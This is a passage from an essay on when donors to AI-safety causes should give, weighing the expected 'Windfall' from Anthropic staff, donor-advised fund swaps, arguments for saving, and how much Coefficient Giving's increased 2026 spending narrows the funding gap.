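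A second reply was that donors who are unsure should pay for work that would settle their doubts. One commenter suggested listing the questions whose answers would change your strategy, then looking for projects that could answer them. This is sensible for someone who can fund a researcher for six months, but a donor with $1,000 could instead ask more people for advice.

Others thought that the argument for waiting to learn could justify waiting forever, since donors will always know more a year later. If AI becomes dangerous soon, that knowledge would come too late for new projects to succeed. The commenter who first raised the problem agreed that it didn't outweigh the reasons to give early.

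However, the first large grants from Anthropic staff should show by autumn 2027 which groups the new donors favour. A donor who waits until then can give to good groups the new donors missed, which nobody can identify today. This reason to wait is strongest for donors who don't already know a promising group, and weakest for those who have followed one closely and expect large funders to discover it.

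Donors who wait in order to learn more should keep their money where it can still go to any kind of group. A donor whose money is already in a donor-advised fund (DAF), which generally can't give to lobbying groups, might find someone who wants to support a 501(c)(3) charity and swap. The DAF gives to that person's charity, and that person gives the same amount to the donor's chosen lobbying group.

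Some people would keep the money much longer. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast from July 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argued that a philanthropist who expects AI to transform the economy could plausibly multiply her money 10 to 100 times. They made the case for spending most of it once AI was improving very rapidly and could do much of the work, but thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors. Critics replied that other donors' AI shares would rise too, and that people might have lost control of events by then. Predictions of high returns are also doubtful. One forum commenter expected specialist AI funds to return 50% to 100% a year based on past performance, and another answered that funds tend to fall back after a few very good years. It makes more sense to keep a small reserve for a crisis. After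 a serious AI accident, a donor with cash could pay an advocacy group within days, while Anthropic's staff might have to wait for the next date they could sell shares. But a crisis would probably attract many other donors.

### Have large funders already closed the gap?

Vasco Grilo pointed out in his reply to Kaufman that if Coefficient Giving expects the Windfall to make its grants less useful in 2028, it can spend more now and less then. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's November 2022 announcement had already argued more generally that a funder who can predict that its bar will fall should lower it immediately. If all large funders did this perfectly, a dollar would do about as much good now as in 2028, and a small donor would have no reason to hurry.

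Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, said in 2023 that the ideal method would be to compare the value of today's grants with that of future ones, but that its attempts had not produced results it trusted. Instead it chose to spend at roughly half the rate that would use up its capital in about 20 years. It also assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than the available money over the next few years. By late 2026 much more money was on the way, so it had apparently misjudged which would grow faster.

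Coefficient Giving's behaviour in 2026 is closer to what Grilo expected. It plans to spend nearly three times as much on AI this year as last, partly because it expects the Windfall and partly because it thinks transformative AI may come sooner.

The next table shows how much this narrows the gap, with a different level of spending by Coefficient in each row. It uses Manifund's figures and assumes that all other funders give $0.85 billion in 2026 and, with the Windfall, $2.7 billion in 2027. The last two columns divide the good a dollar does in 2026 by the good it would do in 2027, ignoring returns on savings.

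| Coefficient's AI giving in 2026 and 2027 ($ billion) | Field's total in 2026 ($ billion) | Field's total in 2027 ($ billion) | h = 1 | h = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.85 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.85 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first row, Coefficient keeps spending at Manifund's figure for 2025. The second and third rows are closer to what it is doing, and in them the advantage of giving now is between a tenth and a third smaller. The advantage would disappear, as in the last row, only if Coefficient spent about $1.9 billion in 2026 and almost nothing in 2027.

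Coefficient does not seem to think the gap has closed. In September it said that resources received now are worth more than resources arriving in two years, which would not be true if it had finished moving its spending forward. Its shortage of grantmakers helps explain why. In 2025 one LessWrong commenter guessed that Coefficient could already afford to spend ten times as much but was held back by caution and difficulty expanding its grantmaking. It also can't spend the new donors' money before they give it, and it has to keep some of its own in reserve in case they never do.

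Funders also close the gap for some groups but not others. Redwood Research has a two-year grant from Coefficient, so a donor who wants to support it loses little by waiting until that grant comes up for renewal. The gap is widest for groups that no large funder has backed yet but one probably will. 80,000 Hours was in that position in the years that Kaufman regrets.
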